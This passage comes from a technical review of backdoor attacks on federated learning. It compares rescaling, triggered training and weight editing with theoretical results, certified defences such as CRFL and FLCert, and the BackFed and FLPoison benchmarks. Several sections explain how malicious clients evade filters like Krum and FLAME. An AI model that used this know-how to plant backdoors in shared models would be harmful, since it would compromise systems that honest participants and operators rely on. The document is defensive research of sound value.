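Most direct comparisons come from researchers presenting a rival attack. Wen and colleagues found that Neurotoxin lasted longer than the ordinary attack but took hold slowly and did worse overall than their own anticipation attack. They had to modify Neurotoxin to estimate the important weights from the attacker's own clean data, because an attacker selected at random rarely sees the previous round's update. Fang and Chen's F3BA outlasted Neurotoxin on Tiny-ImageNet.

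Lian and colleagues found no study in their review that compared a coordinated attack with Neurotoxin, Chameleon or IBA under the same schedule. In their own test, a single randomly selected attacker did worse with an adapted version of Neurotoxin than without it. They warn that their version may underperform a well-tuned original, but the longer backdoor lifespans with Neurotoxin may also depend on the uninterrupted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' main tests.

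## What theorems and formal models establish

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, whereas a defence that passes experiments may still fail against an attack nobody has tried. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and most proofs about federated backdoors assume simpler models or weaker attackers than those used in experiments.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues introduced edge-case backdoors in 2020, along with three formal results. The first links backdoors to adversarial examples. If small changes to certain inputs can fool a model, then a small change to the model's weights can make it give the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs.

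The theorem concerns a fully connected network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. No layer may lengthen a vector passing through it. The attacker has a list of ordinary inputs and a list of K edge-case inputs. For each edge-case input, some change shorter than ε makes the network output the attacker's label. The activations of all the listed inputs must also be linearly independent at one layer, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

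Under these assumptions, the attacker can change that layer alone so that the network gives the attacker's label on every edge-case input and the same output as before on every listed ordinary input. The change need be no larger than:

ε × √K / s

Here s is the smallest singular value of the table of activations, which is close to zero when the activations are nearly dependent.

In the proof, the new weights must satisfy two conditions. Each ordinary input must produce the same output at this layer as before, and each edge-case input must produce the output that its altered version used to produce. The later layers are unchanged, so they turn that output into the attacker's label. The conditions are linear equations, and independence guarantees a solution.

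In an invented example, a layer has weights (0.6, 0.4), and the model answers "bird" if the layer's output exceeds 0.5. A bird photograph with activations (1, 0) gives 0.6, and a green car with activations (0, 1) gives 0.4. Altering the car's activations to (0.3, 1) raises the output to 0.58, so the model answers "bird". The attacker can get the same output from the unaltered car by changing the weights to (0.6, 0.58), and the bird photograph still gives 0.6. This moves the weights by 0.18, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.3.

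The theorem guarantees clean accuracy only on the listed inputs, and the new weights also affect other inputs. For example, another car with activations (0.1, 0.9) used to give 0.42 and now gives 0.58, so the model classifies it as a bird too.

The theorem's contrapositive is that robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples. If no weight change within the limit creates the backdoor, then at least one edge-case input has no adversarial alteration smaller than ε. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out backdoors without first solving the problem of adversarial examples, which they call a major open problem.

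This argument depends on the size limit. If the activations are independent, a backdoor exists even without adversarial examples, because the attacker could give the green car the same output as a real bird. Adversarial examples show that a small change is enough. A companion bound shows that the change must be larger when edge-case and ordinary inputs produce similar activations, which supports choosing unusual inputs.

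The independence assumption is demanding because the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are listed examples, so covering all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would require at least 50,000 inputs. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. It does not model averaging, honest updates or client selection, so it does not rule out a defence that stops the attacker from moving the global model to those weights.

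### Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

The other two results concern a defender who has the trained model and a function that gives the correct answer for any input. Wang and colleagues count an input as a backdoor whenever the model's answer differs from the function's.

They prove that checking for such a disagreement is NP-hard. A method that did it quickly for every network could also quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Nobody has found a fast general method for 3-SAT.

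The proof turns the list of clauses into a ReLU network whose inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. With 20 clauses, the network counts the satisfied ones and subtracts 19, so it outputs 1 if all 20 hold and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues also show that fractional inputs give a positive output only if some input made up of 0s and 1s does. Checking whether this network ever differs from one that always outputs 0 therefore determines whether all the clauses can be true at once.

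NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so typical trained networks may be easier to check. The definition also counts every ordinary mistake as a backdoor. A defender who looks only for small trigger patches, or who accepts occasional errors, has a different and possibly easier task.

Third, a backdoor can occupy a region so small that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss it. Wang and colleagues compare two single-neuron networks whose n inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. One network always outputs 0, and the other outputs the amount by which the average input exceeds ½. When the average is below ½, both networks have zero output and zero gradient, so the gradient does not indicate where they differ.

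The published proof wrongly bounds the probability of the region above the threshold of ½ at e^(−n/2). The average of uniform values exceeds ½ half the time, so a random search would find the region almost at once. Raising the threshold to ¾ repairs the argument. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value, then bounds the probability at e^(−n/8), or about 3 × 10^(−43) for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

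Even the repaired result covers only an artificial pair of networks and searches that start from random inputs. Defences that reconstruct triggers start from real images, where the gradient is usually not zero. Anyone who read the neuron's weights would also see the threshold immediately.

### CRFL: noise and a certified radius

Certified defences guarantee individual predictions against a limited attacker. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, give the first such method designed for backdoors in federated learning:

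1. In each round, the server averages the updates and shrinks the whole global model if its length exceeds a bound. Norm clipping, by contrast, shrinks individual updates.
2. The server adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and sends the noisy model to the clients.
3. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the clipped model.
4. The copies vote on each test input. The server abstains if the winner's lead is too small to be statistically reliable.

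The server needs only the combined update, so the method could in principle work with secure aggregation.

The proof compares the actual training run with a hypothetical one in which the attacker behaved honestly. Because of the noise, each run produces a distribution of possible models, and the attack shifts its mean. If the two means are a distance d apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, is d²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise therefore makes the distributions harder to tell apart. After the attack, both runs follow the same procedure, which cannot increase the divergence.

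Let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up. The attack cannot have changed the winner if the divergence is at most:

V = −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

Shares of 70% and 10% allow a divergence of 0.32, while shares of 50% and 40% allow only 0.006.

Xie and colleagues convert this limit into a radius, which is the largest change the attacker could have made to each poisoned training example without changing the prediction. For one attacker, leaving out the effect of later honest rounds, it is:

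radius = σ × √(V/2) / (L × a)

L limits how fast the gradient can change when a training example changes. The attacker's strength, a, is the product of its weight in the average, the rescaling factor γ, the number of local training steps, the local learning rate and the poisoned share of each batch.

The MNIST experiments had 20 clients and one attacker. The attacker took 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, poisoned 5% of each batch and used γ = 10. These values give a = 0.00075. With σ = 0.01, L = 4.1 and vote shares of 70% and 10%, the radius is about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that covers turning one black pixel white, but not two. Raising γ to 100 cuts the radius to 0.13.

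The radius does not cover an attacker who trains longer, poisons more examples or rescales more than the formula assumes. It also assumes that all malicious clients attack together in a single round. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, object that a malicious client can change its data arbitrarily, so one client could break the guarantee with a different attack. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the analysis to repeated attacks, but their experiments cover only single-round attacks.

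Another gap in the reported radii is that they count changes to the poisoned images but not to their labels. The attackers in the experiments relabelled these images, but Xie and colleagues calculated L for examples whose labels stay the same.

The proof also requires a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Logistic regression, the only type of model in the experiments, meets this condition, but neural networks generally do not. F3BA's success against CRFL on neural networks therefore does not contradict the theorem.

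More training noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy, as it did in Fang and Chen's tests. The noise added for the final vote lowers accuracy only slightly.

In theory, the radius grows without limit as more honest rounds follow the attack. It did not grow in the experiments, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the limits of computer arithmetic. But the clipping bound was at least 200 times the noise level, and at that ratio each honest round adds too little for the radius to grow noticeably over any realistic number of rounds.

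### Voting over separately trained models

FLCert's guarantee assumes a limit on how many clients are malicious, but not on what they do. In its simpler version, the server uses a fixed rule to divide the clients into non-overlapping groups. Each group trains its own global model, and the models vote on each test input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so m malicious clients can move at most m votes from the winner to the runner-up.

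Suppose 400 of 500 models label a digit "7" and 60 label it "1". If 169 clients are malicious, the worst result is 231 votes to 229, so the prediction is still "7". With 170, the vote could be tied, and FLCert breaks ties in favor of the lower digit, "1". The guarantee applies to any attack, including rescaling and weight editing, and the models can be neural networks.

A second version, the original method in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), uses random groups that may overlap. If 50 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each group has ten members, about 60% of possible groups contain no attacker. The winning label's lead must then exceed about 81 percentage points for the guarantee to hold. There are usually too many possible groups to train a model for each, so the server trains models for only a sample of them, and the guarantee has a small chance of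 being wrong.

Cao and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantees than these are possible without assumptions about how each group trains. In an MNIST experiment with 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, a system with 500 groups had a certified accuracy of 81%, the minimum share of test images it would classify correctly whatever the malicious clients did.

Each group in that experiment had only two clients on average, who together held about 120 images. That may be enough for simple digits, but harder tasks need more data, which is the main reason to pool clients. The number of models also has to grow with the number of attackers. Tolerating 1,000 malicious phones would take more than 2,000 models, however many honest phones there were, and a keyboard that makes predictions on the phone could hardly run them all.

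CRFL and FLCert both compare a poisoned model with a clean one on the same test input. If the trigger also fools the clean model, as a tuned trigger might, the guarantee certifies a wrong answer. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this problem in centralised training with a guarantee that covers limited changes to the training data and the test input together. It combines noise or voting during training with noise on the test input, and obtains guarantees on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adapting it to federated learning would mean accounting for a client that poisons all of its data.

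### A guarantee for reconstructed triggers

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that trains the model against reconstructed triggers. It proves that if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one, the defence cannot make the model fit the backdoor better than before, meaning that the model's total error on triggered inputs, measured against the label the attacker wants, does not fall.

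The proof covers a one-layer model with one honest and one malicious client. The required closeness also depends on the real trigger, so a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check the condition.

Zhang and colleagues also measured attack success in the same two-client setting on MNIST, because a guarantee about error alone does not determine how often the attack succeeds. When the attacker took part continuously, FLIP reduced the success rate from 64% to 5% and clean accuracy from 83% to 81%.

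### Hammer and Anvil: ordering attacks by distance

*Hammer and Anvil* proposes a broader but less rigorous theory, which orders attacks by a single number:

δ = length of (expected honest update − expected malicious update)

If the expected honest update is (0.1, 0) and the malicious one is (0.4, 0.4), the difference is (0.3, 0.4) and δ is 0.5.

The theory divides defences into two types. The "anvil" consists of filters and robust aggregation, which work best when δ is large because malicious updates then stand out. The "hammer" removes the backdoor after aggregation, usually by fine-tuning on clean data. It works best when δ is small, because undoing a large change would also damage the main task.

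Suppose a filter stops every attack with δ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 3. An attacker can then succeed with a δ between 3 and 5. The paper conjectures that some pairs of defences leave no such gap.

The paper calls its main claims propositions and corollaries but supports them with informal reasoning and does not prove that the thresholds exist. According to one corollary, every anvil defence removes all backdoors beyond some distance. This conflicts with the paper's own attack on the median of means, in which two malicious clients succeed by making their updates extremely long. The distance δ also ignores direction, so two updates with the same δ can have very different effects.

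### The full-information adversary

The experiments use an unusually strong attacker, who knows the server's aggregation rule and its settings and sees every honest update before submitting their own. Against Krum, for example, the attacker tries points on the line between the average honest update and the malicious update they want to submit, then submits the most malicious point that Krum would still select.

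The paper designs attacks of this kind against 13 defences but tests them against only seven. It assumes the other six would fail because they rely on similar principles or include a component that had already failed. All seven failed with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and Krum, norm clipping and fine-tuning each failed with one.

The paper then combined six of these defences with fine-tuning. The table shows how many malicious clients the attacker needed on CIFAR-10 for the attack to work at least half the time. Multi-Metrics filters models by three measures of distance at once.

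| Defence | Clients needed, defence alone | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success, with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

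The first three combinations withstood eight malicious clients, the most the experiments allowed. They also did so on MNIST and with non-IID data. However, a backdoor that works 35.5% of the time could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. With eight attackers, fine-tuning also reduced clean accuracy by about five points for FLAME and four for Krum, though not for Multi-Metrics.

The attacker may be weaker than its name suggests. The paper argues informally that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter combined with fine-tuning, so it reuses its attacks on the filters against the combinations. An attacker could instead simulate the fine-tuning and train a backdoor to survive it, much as Wen and colleagues' anticipating attack simulates later honest rounds. The experiments do not include such an attack, so the three combinations that remained unbroken support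 the conjecture but do not prove it.

The server also needs clean data. In the CIFAR-10 tests it had 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set, slightly fewer than the average client had. The paper suggests getting this data from public sources, volunteers or a trusted client. That may be feasible for a group of hospitals, but it is harder where data are too private to collect or where public data differ from what clients hold.

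### Where the three injection methods fall

*Hammer and Anvil* classifies model replacement, constrain-and-scale and DBA as large-δ attacks and Neurotoxin as a small-δ attack, but does not report measured values of δ for them. The placement of the three injection methods below is therefore inferred, partly from how filters treated their updates.

Rescaling is the easiest attack to place. Near convergence, honest updates largely cancel out, so their average is small, and multiplying a malicious update by 100 makes δ roughly 100 times as large. δ is smaller if the attacker scales only up to a clipping bound. DBA's label probably fits its rescaled version better than the unscaled version that Lian and colleagues audited.

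Training on triggered data can produce updates of almost any length. Wang and colleagues measured these lengths and found that ordinary training on edge cases often moved the model far enough for Krum to reject the update. Projection keeps δ small but makes the attack more complicated.

Weight editing also covers a wide range of δ. Subnet replacement changes few weights but by a lot, and Multi-Krum and FLAME usually stopped it, which suggests a large δ. The same filters accepted most updates from layer-wise poisoning, which suggests a small δ. F3BA's δ could be large or small, depending on the size of the weights it flips.

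## How surveys and benchmarks classify and compare the methods

Surveys sort federated backdoor attacks by what the attacker alters, when the attack happens, or how several attackers cooperate. The same attack can therefore have different labels in different surveys. Benchmarks run many attacks and defences under the same settings, and some of their results contradict the papers that introduced the methods.

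### Data poisoning and model poisoning

The most common division is between data poisoning and model poisoning. In their 2023 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compare 16 attacks by the techniques of each kind that they use. They divide data poisoning into semantic and artificial triggers, and model poisoning into scaling the update, constraining it to avoid detection, replacing gradients, and poisoning only part of the model. They list model replacement under both headings, but the edge-case attack and DBA only under data poisoning.

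The survey also records the access each attack needs. It lists the edge-case attack as black-box, meaning the attacker only has to replace the client's data, and DBA as white-box, meaning the attacker also manipulates training. The white-box label fits poorly with classifying DBA as data poisoning alone. The mismatch probably arises because DBA's attackers can submit their updates either unscaled or scaled up.

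Dao and colleagues classify model replacement only as model poisoning. Their benchmark, BackFed, treats the trigger and the manipulation of the update as separate components that an experimenter can combine. This makes it easy to test the same trigger with and without rescaling.

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues (2025) add a hybrid class for attacks that alter the data as well as the training or the update. This class includes the edge-case attack, model replacement, DBA and Neurotoxin. In the results, however, they merge it with data poisoning because both kinds of attack have a chosen target. A figure for "data poisoning" in their benchmark, FLPoison, may therefore describe an attack that rescales its updates.

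### Classifying by phase

*Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks by phase: data collection, local training or aggregation. Versions of the edge-case attack appear in all three phases. The basic version changes the data, another changes the training by projecting the update, and a third also scales the update to influence aggregation. Model replacement appears under both training and aggregation.

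This scheme shows how an attack can develop as the attacker gains more access, but its third phase is misleading. Wan and colleagues say an aggregation-phase attacker controls the algorithm that combines the updates. In model replacement, however, the attacker controls only a client, and the server still applies its normal rule.

The survey rates data poisoning as weak and short-lived but needing few resources. It rates aggregation-phase attacks as the strongest and among the longest-lasting, but needing the most resources. These ratings are qualitative and fit later attacks poorly. For example, A3FL, which trains on a tuned trigger without changing the normal training program, had a 97% success rate in BackFed's image test.

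Wan and colleagues also consider how wireless networks affect client selection. Servers are more likely to select clients with fast processors and good connections. A client with a poor connection spends more of each round uploading and has less time to train. An attacker close to the base station may therefore be selected more often, and have more time to train in each round, than a random-selection model predicts.

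### Separating the channel from the coordination

Lian and colleagues classify 19 studies of coordinated attacks by whether the clients poison only their data (12 studies), manipulate only their updates (one) or do both (six). Separate columns record what the attackers divide among themselves, how they enter a round and whether there is a central server. These columns can show differences between two data-poisoning attacks, such as how many clients they need and how often those clients take part.

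The survey classifies DBA and FCBA as data poisoning, although FCBA's attackers multiplied their updates by 100 in the original experiments. The classification reflects the attacks' distinguishing feature, the division of the trigger among clients, but not everything those clients did. The survey does not classify edge-case attacks, model replacement or F3BA because it covers only coordinated attacks.

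### Four attacks in six schemes

The table compares these classifications with the division into triggered training, rescaling and weight editing. Where a source does not classify an attack, the entry is in italics and follows from the scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Edge-case attack | Model replacement | DBA | F3BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Data | Data and model | Data | *Data and model* |
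| Dao and colleagues | Data | Model | Data | *Model* |
| FLPoison | Hybrid | Hybrid | Hybrid | *Hybrid* |
| Wan and colleagues | Any of three phases, depending on the version | Training and aggregation | *Data collection* | *Training* |
| Lian and colleagues | Not coded | Not coded | Data | Not coded |
| Method of injection | Triggered training, sometimes with rescaling | Triggered training and rescaling | Triggered training, sometimes with rescaling | Weight editing and triggered training |

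Much of the disagreement comes from giving one label to an attack that has several versions. The labels also group attacks that change the update in very different ways. BackFed classes both model replacement and F3BA as model poisoning, but model replacement lengthens the whole update, whereas F3BA flips the signs of about 1% of the weights. A server that only limits the update's length would therefore respond to them very differently.

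### Comparing the three injection methods

Comparing the attacks by method more closely reflects the choices that attackers and defenders face. The results below come from different experiments, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

| | Training on triggered data | Rescaling | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Wang and colleagues' basic edge-case attack needs only the client's data. | Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker needs the client's software and an estimate of N/η. | Fang and Chen's attacker needs the client's software and two copies of the global model. |
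| Visible sign in the update | Edge-case updates were long enough for Krum to reject them in Wang and colleagues' tests. | The update has the same direction but up to 100 times the length in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image task. | Few layers differ. Multi-Krum and FLAME accepted 93% of Zhuang and colleagues' updates on ResNet-18. |
| Dependence on being selected | High. One unscaled update gave at most 2.7% average success in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. | Low without a defence. One turn gave almost 100% success in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests. | High for layer-wise poisoning. Zhuang and colleagues' attack worked every fifth round but failed every tenth. |
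| Defences that worked | Krum and Multi-Krum held a fixed trigger to 5% and 12% in Dao and colleagues' image tests. | Norm clipping and the trimmed mean held a single-round attack below 1% in Dao and colleagues' image tests. | FedBAP held layer-wise poisoning below 3% in Yan and colleagues' main tests. |
| Defences that failed | The trimmed mean and FLAME left the same fixed trigger at 83% and 84%. | Krum and FoolsGold left the same attack at 76% and 100%. | FLAME left layer-wise poisoning at 72% to 96% in Yan and colleagues' tests. |

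The trimmed mean stopped attacks that rescaled the update, but not attacks that only trained on data containing the trigger. Rescaling gives the update extreme values in many weights, which the trimmed mean removes. An unscaled update can stay within the normal range and add a little of the backdoor each time.

### BackFed's common settings

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because published experiments differed in many ways at once, including how often attackers took part. The Dirichlet parameter α, which controls how unevenly labels are split among simulated clients, ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, where lower values make the split more uneven. The experiments also differed in whether plain averaging gave more weight to clients with more data.

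BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. Its main image experiments use CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. For CIFAR-10, it splits the data among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5 and selects 10 clients per round. For FEMNIST, it uses the dataset's natural split by writer, with 3,550 clients and 30 selected per round.

In the main experiments, 10% of clients are malicious and the server selects clients at random. Attackers put the trigger on 20 of every 64 training images. They attack for 300 rounds after the model has converged, and training then continues without them for another 300. The attackers do not know the server's aggregation rule, and the server has no clean data.

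For each attack, Dao and colleagues report the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the backdoor's lifespan with a threshold of 50%. The results under plain averaging were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
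| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| DBA | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |

IBA ranked first on both datasets, but the order of the other attacks changed. Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale images leave less room to tune a trigger, which would explain A3FL's weaker result on FEMNIST. The edge-case attack and DBA have lifespans of zero on CIFAR-10 because they were already below 50% when the attack ended, so lifespan does not measure how quickly they faded.

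Some of IBA's success comes from its trigger rather than from poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the trigger fooled the global model up to 60% of the time before any attacker had poisoned a local model.

Dao and colleagues tested model replacement on two text tasks, next-word prediction and sentiment analysis, with all of the attackers' examples poisoned. On both tasks, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% throughout the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. The server had received malicious updates for 200 rounds, so this durability does not apply to a client selected for only one round.

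### How BackFed ranks the defences

The next table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 under some of the server rules. BackdoorIndicator detects backdoors by adding a harmless test task to the global model and checking how clients' training affects that task.

| Server rule | Fixed trigger | DBA | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
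| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100.0% |

Krum did best against the fixed trigger and DBA. Multi-Krum also kept both attacks' success rates low, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. It identified 82% of the malicious updates in the IBA test, yet IBA still succeeded every time. Rejecting malicious updates gives little protection against a trigger that can fool the model without them.

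The robust learning rate appears to be the strongest defence against IBA, and on FEMNIST it also held A3FL's attack success to 0.2%. But a FEMNIST model trained from scratch with this rule and no attack was only 28% accurate, compared with 75% under plain averaging, so the low attack success may partly reflect a model that had learned little. BackdoorIndicator wrongly flagged honest updates 99% of the time in rounds with no attacker.

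Attacks succeeded more often against some defences than against plain averaging. Filters can help an attacker by discarding honest updates, but the server's learning rate may also have contributed. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for the defences that use one, and their experiments show that a backdoor takes longer to establish when the steps are small. If the trimmed mean moved the global model further in each round than plain averaging did, the difference between their results may not come only from how they treat outliers.

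The detectors' ranking also changed with the dataset. Against the fixed trigger, DeepSight identified 10% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 94% on FEMNIST, while Multi-Krum identified 83% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on FEMNIST.

Krum's failure against rescaling needs a similar qualification. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chose one of them. This happened on CIFAR-10 but not on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, where Krum held the attack to 0.6%. They say all malicious clients took part in the same round, which would mean ten attackers in a round of ten clients on CIFAR-10 and 355 attackers in a round of 30 clients on FEMNIST. The number of honest clients in these rounds is therefore unclear, so the test is weak evidence of how Krum behaves when attackers are a minority.

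### Why DBA weakens under random selection

Dao and colleagues argue that DBA works best when the attackers take part together, because the server then combines updates for all the pieces of the trigger in the same round. When the server selects clients at random, different pieces enter the model in different rounds, and their updates don't reinforce one another consistently.

If 10 of 100 clients are attackers and 10 clients are selected per round, only about 0.8% of rounds include at least four attackers, the minimum needed to cover a trigger with four pieces. A 300-round attack would average only two or three such rounds.

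Other results suggest that client selection is not the whole explanation. Lian and colleagues also selected clients at random, and their split trigger almost matched the full one on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In FLPoison, every client takes part in every round, but DBA still did worse on average than a fixed trigger. A split trigger may need more local training than it was given, which could matter as much as timing.

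### FLPoison's results on backdoors

FLPoison tests 15 poisoning attacks against 17 defences. Each pairing runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data, and with one local training step per round and with several, for 2,040 settings in total. Eight of the attacks try only to damage the model, and six others are backdoors or similar targeted attacks.

The table averages their results over all defences, both kinds of data and both training methods. Without an attack, average clean accuracy was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

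| Attack | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 94.2% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| DBA | 93.3% | 39.6% | 69.3% | 63.3% |
| Model replacement | 69.9% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 57.3% |
| Edge-case | 84.5% | 59.7% | 66.2% | 40.5% |
| Neurotoxin | 82.9% | 52.2% | 69.0% | 25.5% |
| Alternating minimisation | 88.6% | 43.0% | 58.2% | 5.1% |

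The simplest attack, a fixed trigger, did best on both datasets. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attack having few settings to adjust, whereas model replacement and Neurotoxin need tuning for each dataset and training method. They also name DBA and the edge-case attack among the three strongest. Their averages only partly support this, because DBA came last on MNIST and model replacement beat the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10.

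Alternating minimisation may have been tested on an unsuitable task. Bhagoji and colleagues designed it to make the model mislabel one chosen image, and a low success rate on a trigger pattern is little evidence of how well it does that.

More local training helped most targeted attacks. On MNIST with IID data, Neurotoxin's average success rose from 15% with one local step to 75% with several. An attacker that trains for longer before sending its update can better fit both the backdoor and the normal task.

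On CIFAR-10, the defences with the lowest average attack success were Multi-Krum and Krum, at 9% each, and Bulyan, at 11%. FLAME's average was 18%, compared with 58% for plain averaging. On MNIST, FLTrust had the lowest average, at 19%, followed by FLAME at 22%. These averages include ordinary label flipping, which rarely succeeded, so they understate how well the stronger backdoors worked.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also combine accuracy and security in one score:

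score = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success rate

A perfect defence scores 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 with IID data but about 1.6 with non-IID data. The score weights accuracy and resistance to backdoors equally, so a defence that preserves accuracy but lets every attack succeed scores 1, as does one that stops every attack by reducing accuracy to zero. An operator therefore needs to see accuracy and attack success rate separately.

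### Where shared settings contradict earlier claims

The claim that DBA is stronger than a single shared trigger has the least support. DBA did worse than the fixed trigger in both of BackFed's image tests and, on average, in both of FLPoison's. In their audit, Lian and colleagues attribute much of DBA's original advantage to its larger number of malicious updates.

Model replacement preserved clean accuracy in the 2018 experiments but not in FLPoison, where average accuracy on MNIST was about 25 points lower than without an attack. Lachnit and Karame observed that several attackers could overshoot if each scaled up an update in the same round. The 2018 result applies more safely to a single attacker with a well-chosen scaling factor.

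The results for Neurotoxin and Chameleon also depended on giving all attackers the same dataset, as the original experiments had done. Dao and colleagues found that both methods were less effective at making backdoors last when the attackers held different data. Each attacker then avoids different weights or learns different image features, so their updates work together less well.

Some differences in results came from coding errors. Dao and colleagues report that A3FL's original program allowed poisoned images to take impossible pixel values, and that the attack became significantly weaker when they corrected this. It still reached 97% on CIFAR-10, so the conclusion that tuned triggers work largely holds, though the effect is smaller. They also found that 3DFed, another attack, had been tested against a faulty version of DeepSight that was much worse at detecting malicious updates.

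The two benchmarks' results differ most for FLAME. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend it, but in BackFed the fixed trigger still succeeded 84% of the time against it on CIFAR-10. FLPoison includes all clients in every round, while BackFed selects ten at random, so FLAME clusters different groups of updates. BackFed's attackers also start from a converged model. Because of these differences, neither result shows how well FLAME works in general.

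### What the comparisons cannot settle

The benchmarks share several settings, so agreement between them is not fully independent. BackFed and FLPoison both poison 20 images in a batch of 64, a setting they take from earlier attack papers, and both use α = 0.5 for their artificial non-IID splits. Lian and colleagues use the same α and, on MNIST, the same number of poisoned images. If these choices favour one kind of attack, all three comparisons will be biased in the same way.

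Most of the evidence also comes from small images. FLPoison uses only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and BackFed limits its models to fewer than 20 million weights. Dao and colleagues acknowledge they do not cover medical data or time series, such as sensor readings. The changes in ranking between CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST suggest results for these other kinds of data could differ considerably.

A defence can also do well because nobody adapted the attack to it. BackFed's attackers do not know the aggregation rule, and its Krum result of 5% comes from an ordinary fixed trigger. In *Hammer and Anvil*, an attacker who knew the rule and saw the honest updates defeated Krum with one malicious client among 20. The two tests assume different attackers, and an operator who expects a well-informed one would need the harder test.

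Poor tuning can also harm defences. In FLPoison, FoolsGold and DeepSight failed to run properly on CIFAR-10 because their settings did not suit the task. Norm clipping barely reduced average attack success there, but Sun and colleagues had shown that its effect depends heavily on the clipping bound, so results from a single bound do not show how well clipping could work with others.

The main results of both benchmarks omit weight-editing attacks such as F3BA, subnet replacement and layer-wise poisoning, so the evidence on these attacks still comes from their inventors and from researchers proposing new attacks or defences. A useful comparison would test weight editing and ordinary triggered training with the same trigger, the same sequence of selected clients and the same opportunity to adapt to each defence.

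## Evidence from production conditions

In most of the simulations, attackers make up 1% to 20% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could realistically control so many phones, and that production systems are therefore much safer than earlier research suggested.

Their experiments tested only untargeted poisoning, which lowers the model's overall accuracy, so any conclusion about backdoors has to be inferred from the results. Two of the four authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, which runs systems of the kind they were assessing.

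### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on compromised clients at about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The data poisoning limit is higher because the attacker does not have to break into the phone's software. Both figures come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not counts of infected phones.

Their main argument is the cost of compromising clients. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them (remove the built-in restrictions on software), rent an existing network of infected phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. The same access would let the attacker steal passwords or commit bank fraud, which may be more profitable.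 An insider at the app's developer might compromise 10% of clients or more, but would probably control the server too.

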